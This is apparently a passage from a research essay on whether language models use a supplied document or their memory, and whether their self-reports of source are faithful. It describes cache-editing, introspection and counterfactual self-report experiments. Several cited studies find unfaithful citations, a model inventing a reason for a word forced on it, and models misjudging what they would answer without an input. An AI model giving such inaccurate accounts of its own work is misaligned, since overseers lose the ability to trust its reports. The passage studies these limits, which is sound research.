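Yu and colleagues found similar resilience in their May experiments. When they replaced the hidden state at the last token with the one from the run without a document, their classifier's AUROC changed by less than 0.01, which they attribute to later layers recovering the information from other positions. Adding noise to one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the AUROC by 0.001, and adding it to seven late layers at once lowered it by 0.021. When the same information exists in many places, disturbing one of them shows little about whether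 the model uses that information.

### Tests for a single run

These methods could still distinguish preemption from overdetermination in one run if a researcher has located the components that deliver the results of reading and recall. The useful evidence is what the recall components do when reading fails, since the model will probably still answer "Paris".

The table lists four tests. The "Velmora run" is the run with no source for "Paris".

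| Test | Reading and recall both ran | The document switched recall off | Memory switched reading off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the result of reading and watch recall | Recall stays the same | Recall starts or grows | Recall stays the same |
| Block the result of reading and hold recall at its original level | Paris | Paris disappears | Paris |
| Copy the result of recall into the Velmora run | Paris | No Paris | Paris |
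| Copy the result of reading into the Velmora run | Paris | Paris | No Paris |

Blocking reading while holding recall at its original level applies the test from Halpern's 2015 definition to a real network. If "Paris" disappears, the document was the only cause and memory was a backup. Recall that grows when the researcher blocks reading also points to a backup. If copying the result of either route into the Velmora run can restore "Paris", both routes carried the answer in the original run, which points to overdetermination. The copying tests don't depend on how the network reacts to damage, because they use only what each route delivered in the undisturbed run.

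The timing of the first test matters. If the document switches recall off in an early layer, blocking the result of reading in a late layer may come too late for recall to start. The answer then disappears without any further intervention, as in the early preemption case described earlier. This result would also show that the document was the cause.

The copying tests need equal care about position. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a component restored in a late layer carries everything that earlier layers contributed. If the researcher restores a hidden state that already combines reading and recall, "Paris" will return whichever route supplied it. If she restores the representation of "France" from an early layer, the model may recall the capital in the Velmora run, although it didn't do so in the original run. She has to copy each route's result from a point after that route has finished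 and before the two routes meet.

Such a point may not exist. If reading and recall follow largely separate circuits and coexist, as in Zhao and colleagues' account, these tests would be feasible and should give the results in the "both ran" column. If the suppression that *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* found also occurs when the document agrees with memory, the results should match the "document switched recall off" column. The column could also vary within one model, depending on the question or the prompt. A finding about ATLAS or Llama-3.1-8B therefore doesn't show what happened in a run of another model, and outside researchers can't run these tests on commercial models whose weights are private.

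Partial results would be harder to interpret. If the document reduced recall from 5 points to 2, the recall components would still be active in the original run and would contribute to the score for "Paris", but 2 points would be too few to produce that answer alone. With the document deleted, memory alone would be enough to produce it.

The tests also don't separate overdetermination from trumping, in which both results reach a late layer but the model uses only the document's. In either case, "Paris" would return in the Velmora run. To distinguish them, a researcher could replace the result of reading with "Lyon" and leave recall alone, then do the reverse. If the answer always matches the result of reading, the document takes priority. But this again creates a conflict, inside the network instead of in the prompt, and Hitchcock's objection to treating trumping as preemption applies to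 it too.

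## Can the model itself report which source it used?

The simplest way to find out where an answer came from is to ask the model. Its reply is a *source report*, and so is a citation. As mentioned earlier, Khan and Bhuyan estimated that roughly one in seven citations is unfaithful. They got this figure by counting citations of passages whose only connection with the claim was four words they had pasted in. On another dataset, the rate was only 2.9%.

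Afendulev and colleagues studied how a model produces a source report, using the capital-of-France experiment described at the start. They prepared 155 facts of eight kinds, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. Each fact had seven one-sentence documents of equal length: one stating the true fact, two stating a false one, two about another subject, and two neutral sentences. Two OLMo models and two Qwen3 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, read a document and answered the question. The model then had to choose "context" or "knowledge" as the source of its answer.

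The models answer "Paris" whether they are given the document naming Paris or the one about Ottawa, but they report "context" as their source in the first case and "knowledge" in the second. The experiment was designed to find out why.

### Editing the model's stored state

When a model processes a token, each layer stores two lists of numbers for it, a *key* and a *value*. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to compute how much attention to give each earlier token, and the values supply the information it takes from that token. The stored keys and values form the *key-value cache*, which lets the model generate each new token without reprocessing the whole conversation.

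The numbers cached for a token depend on the text before it, so the same question leaves different numbers in the cache after a document about Paris than after one about Ottawa. Afendulev and colleagues tested three explanations of the model's report by letting it answer, editing the cache, and only then asking which source it had used.

| How the model might produce its report | Edit after the answer | Reports that changed |
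|---|---|---|
| It re-reads the document | Delete the document's part of the cache, or replace it with another document's | 0% |
| It judges whether its own knowledge would have given this answer | Keep the document and the answer, but replace the cache for the question and answer | 100% |
| It reads a trace left over from answering | The same replacement | 100%, always matching the run that supplied the cache |

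In one test of whether the model re-reads the document to report its source, the model answered "Tokyo" from a false document, and the experimenters then replaced that document with one about Ottawa. The model could quote the new document word for word, but it still reported "context" as its source. In the reverse test, the model answered "Paris" from memory, and the experimenters then inserted a document naming Paris. The model still reported "knowledge".

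The experimenters copied the question-and-answer cache between the two runs that both answered "Paris". When they copied it from the run with the supporting document into the run with the irrelevant one, the report changed from "knowledge" to "context". Copying in the other direction changed the report from "context" to "knowledge". Copying from a run with the same type of document changed nothing. With longer Wikipedia passages, between 97.2% and 100% of the reports matched the run that the cache came from.

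On three of the four models, replacing only the question's part, which covers everything between the document and the answer, changed 75% to 100% of the reports in these pairs. Replacing only the answer's part changed at most 3%. Much of the trace therefore seems to exist before the model writes "Paris".

The experimenters also looked for the trace in the two smaller models. They averaged the difference in cached values between runs with supporting documents and runs with irrelevant ones, then added or subtracted that average. Using three times the average changed 98.9% to 100% of the reports, while random changes of equal size altered at most 1.1%. Using the average itself changed none of the reports in redundant runs.

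A second test avoided exaggerated changes by copying only the part of the cached keys and values that lay along such average differences. This changed 97.9% of reports on OLMo and 100% on Qwen, while copying everything else changed 1.1% and 0%. The trace is therefore a fairly specific part of the cache.

### Availability and use

These results are good evidence that a source report depends on something the model computed while answering. They don't show that the supporting document produced "Paris". The experiment included four kinds of run that bear on this question:

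| Document and instruction | Answer | Report | Does the document state the answer? | Did the document produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Paris | Paris | context | yes | unknown |
| About Ottawa | Paris | knowledge | no | no |
| Names Tokyo; follow the document | Tokyo | context | yes | yes |
| Names Tokyo; prefer your own knowledge | Paris | knowledge | no | no |

The report matches the fourth column in every row, and the last column in every row where we know its value. Either a trace meaning "the document supplied this answer" or one meaning "the document contains this answer" would therefore explain the reports. The two traces could differ only in the redundant run in the top row.

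Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the trace may represent the availability of evidence, its actual use, or both. The instruction to use a relevant document adds another problem, because a model could report "context" based on the document's relevance alone, whatever had produced the answer.

The bottom two rows come from their attempt to separate availability from use by keeping the Tokyo document the same and changing only the instruction. They averaged the instruction's effect on the cached values, then subtracted its effect when the document was irrelevant. Subtracting three times the remaining difference from the answer's cached values in redundant runs changed 77% of Qwen's reports and 31% of OLMo's from "context" to "knowledge".

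This is suggestive, but the two runs being compared also gave different answers, Tokyo and Paris. The measured difference could therefore reflect whether the answer matched the document (support) rather than where the answer came from (provenance). Also, only 48% of items on OLMo and 78% on Qwen showed the answers and reports required for the pattern in the table, fewer than the other results might suggest.

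Another experiment changed the values while the model was answering. The document and memory gave different answers, and the changes always went against the instruction. Pushing the values toward the irrelevant-document condition switched OLMo from the document's answer to the remembered one in 71% of cases, and Qwen in 51%. Pushing them the other way switched OLMo from the remembered answer to the document's in 85% of cases, and Qwen in 73%, though random changes also switched 24% of OLMo's answers in that direction.

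So the trace is connected with the choice of source. But this could be because a judgement that the document is relevant influences both the choice and the later report. In a redundant run, the model might judge the document relevant, recall "Paris" from memory anyway, and report "context".

### How much a "context" report is worth

Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs with the expected answer and original report, so that any change would come from their edits. For a document naming Paris, the expected answer was "Paris" and the expected report was "context". This rule is sensible for studying what changes a report, but it means that every redundant run they kept reported "context" before the edits. The 100% therefore measures how reliably the report follows the cache, not how often the report is right.

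On every model, at least 92% of the redundant runs passed the rule, which limits what a "context" report can show. Suppose the document produced the answer in half of the redundant runs. Even if all of those runs reported "context", they would make up at most 0.50 / 0.92, or 54%, of the runs with that report. The report would therefore raise the probability that the document was the source by at most 4 percentage points.

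A report of "knowledge" in a redundant run would be rarer and could be much more informative. The experiment excluded those runs, along with any in which the model refused or gave a wrong answer, so we don't know whether the model's internal processing differed in them.

A related weakness is that anyone who read the instruction, the document and the answer could have predicted the model's report in every run the experimenters kept. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test of self-knowledge has to rule out this kind of prediction. They examined *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures how strongly a model's hidden states represent the remembered answer and the document's answer. Models could partly predict which of three groups a case fell into, and the paper took this as a sign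 of self-monitoring.

Singh and colleagues gave simple classifiers only the input representations of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers did as well as the models or better. They judged the strength of the remembered answer with an accuracy of 0.50, against 0.46 for Llama 3-70B, and 0.57, against 0.48 for Gemma 3-27B. A model could therefore succeed at the task without inspecting its own state.

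The cache transplants go further by showing that the report depends on an internal state even when the text stays the same. But the original document created that state, which may hold only what a reader could have inferred from the text.

An earlier experiment shows that a model can consult such a state and still give a false report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, forced Claude Opus 4.1 to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he added a representation of "bread" to the model's activity before the reply, it more often claimed that the word was intentional and invented a reason. Adding the representation after the reply had no similar effect, so the report depended on the model's earlier state, even though the model had not chosen the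 word.

Lindsey counts a self-report as genuine only if it depends causally on the state it describes. The report "context" describes a state in which the document produced the answer. The transplants show that the report depends on some state, but they don't show whether it is this one.

### Claims about missing inputs

We could ask the model what it would have answered with less information, instead of asking which source it used, because such claims are easier to check. Javadov and colleagues tested this on ten models that accept text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model received both inputs, gave an answer, and stated what it would have answered from each input alone. The researchers then applied the EITHER/BOTH rule described earlier to these claims and to the model's actual answers.

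| Task | EITHER, claimed | EITHER, actual | BOTH, claimed | BOTH, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres from a plot and a poster | 28.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 38.0% |
| Whether a function is even, odd or neither | 92.6% | 80.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 88.3% | 54.6% | 2.1% | 10.9% |
| Driving questions from two sets of cameras | 41.3% | 59.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% |

On the two middle tasks, where the text and the picture are designed to be redundant, the models reported that either alone would be enough far more often than was true. This is probably because they identified the two versions as equivalent but read pictures less well than text. On the driving questions, they reported that either would be enough less often than was true.

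In a second test, the models received one input and predicted whether the other would change their answer. The actual rate of change exceeded the predicted rate in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and input, and in the other two no answers changed. On film genres, the median actual rate was 70.1% and the median predicted rate was 9.6%. When a model flagged its input as insufficient, it was usually right, but on film genres it did so in only about 14% of the cases where its answer changed.

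Asking for the explanation also affected the answers. The longer prompt changed a median of 59.8% of the open models' film-genre answers when they saw one input, partly because of the exact-match scoring. The main gaps remained in a repeat analysis that used the same prompt on both sides.

Self-reports looked better on the driving questions, which have annotated cameras. When the models' claims picked out a single set of cameras, that set included the annotated camera 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the removal runs. But Javadov and colleagues point out that a model may correctly identify the camera that shows the answer, which is again a judgement of support, without having relied on that camera.

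Their errors are about whether a source would be enough on its own to produce the answer, so they don't show that a model is wrong about which source it used when it answers "context". They suggest that an operator who wants to know whether a model would still answer "Paris" without the document should delete the document and rerun the model instead of asking it.

### Separating availability from use

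Testing whether a model can report its source requires two runs with the same supporting document and the same answer, "Paris", but different sources for that answer. Making the document conflict with the model's memory would reveal the source, but it would also change the answer. Telling the model which source to use could keep the answer the same, but the model might just repeat the instruction in its report.

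The difference therefore has to come from inside the model:

1. Use questions with only one available source to locate the components that deliver the results of reading and recall, and confirm their roles with the blocking and copying tests in the previous section.
2. Give the model the document naming Paris. In one run, block the result of recall while the model answers. In the other, block the result of reading. Keep the pair if both answers are "Paris".
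3. Remove the block and ask for the source, allowing "both" as a reply, since neither of the original two labels fits an overdetermined answer.

If the model reports "context" both when recall was blocked and when reading was blocked, its report depends on whether the document was available. If it reports "context" when recall was blocked and "knowledge" when reading was blocked, this is evidence that its report depends on which source it used.

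Blocking the model from reading the document could also erase its record that the document was relevant, which would change its report for the wrong reason. To check this, the experimenter could delete the document's part of the cache after the model answers, then ask whether the document had named the capital. A correct reply would suggest that the record survived. The check would also need comparison runs with an irrelevant document, because Qwen3-32B sometimes reconstructed a deleted document from its own answer.

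The experimenter should also vary the delay before the source question, which Afendulev and colleagues asked immediately after the answer. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that six models attributed items to their sources almost perfectly within single trials, but that a delay changed which kind of item they attributed best. A trace that identifies the source immediately may therefore fail to identify it ten turns later.
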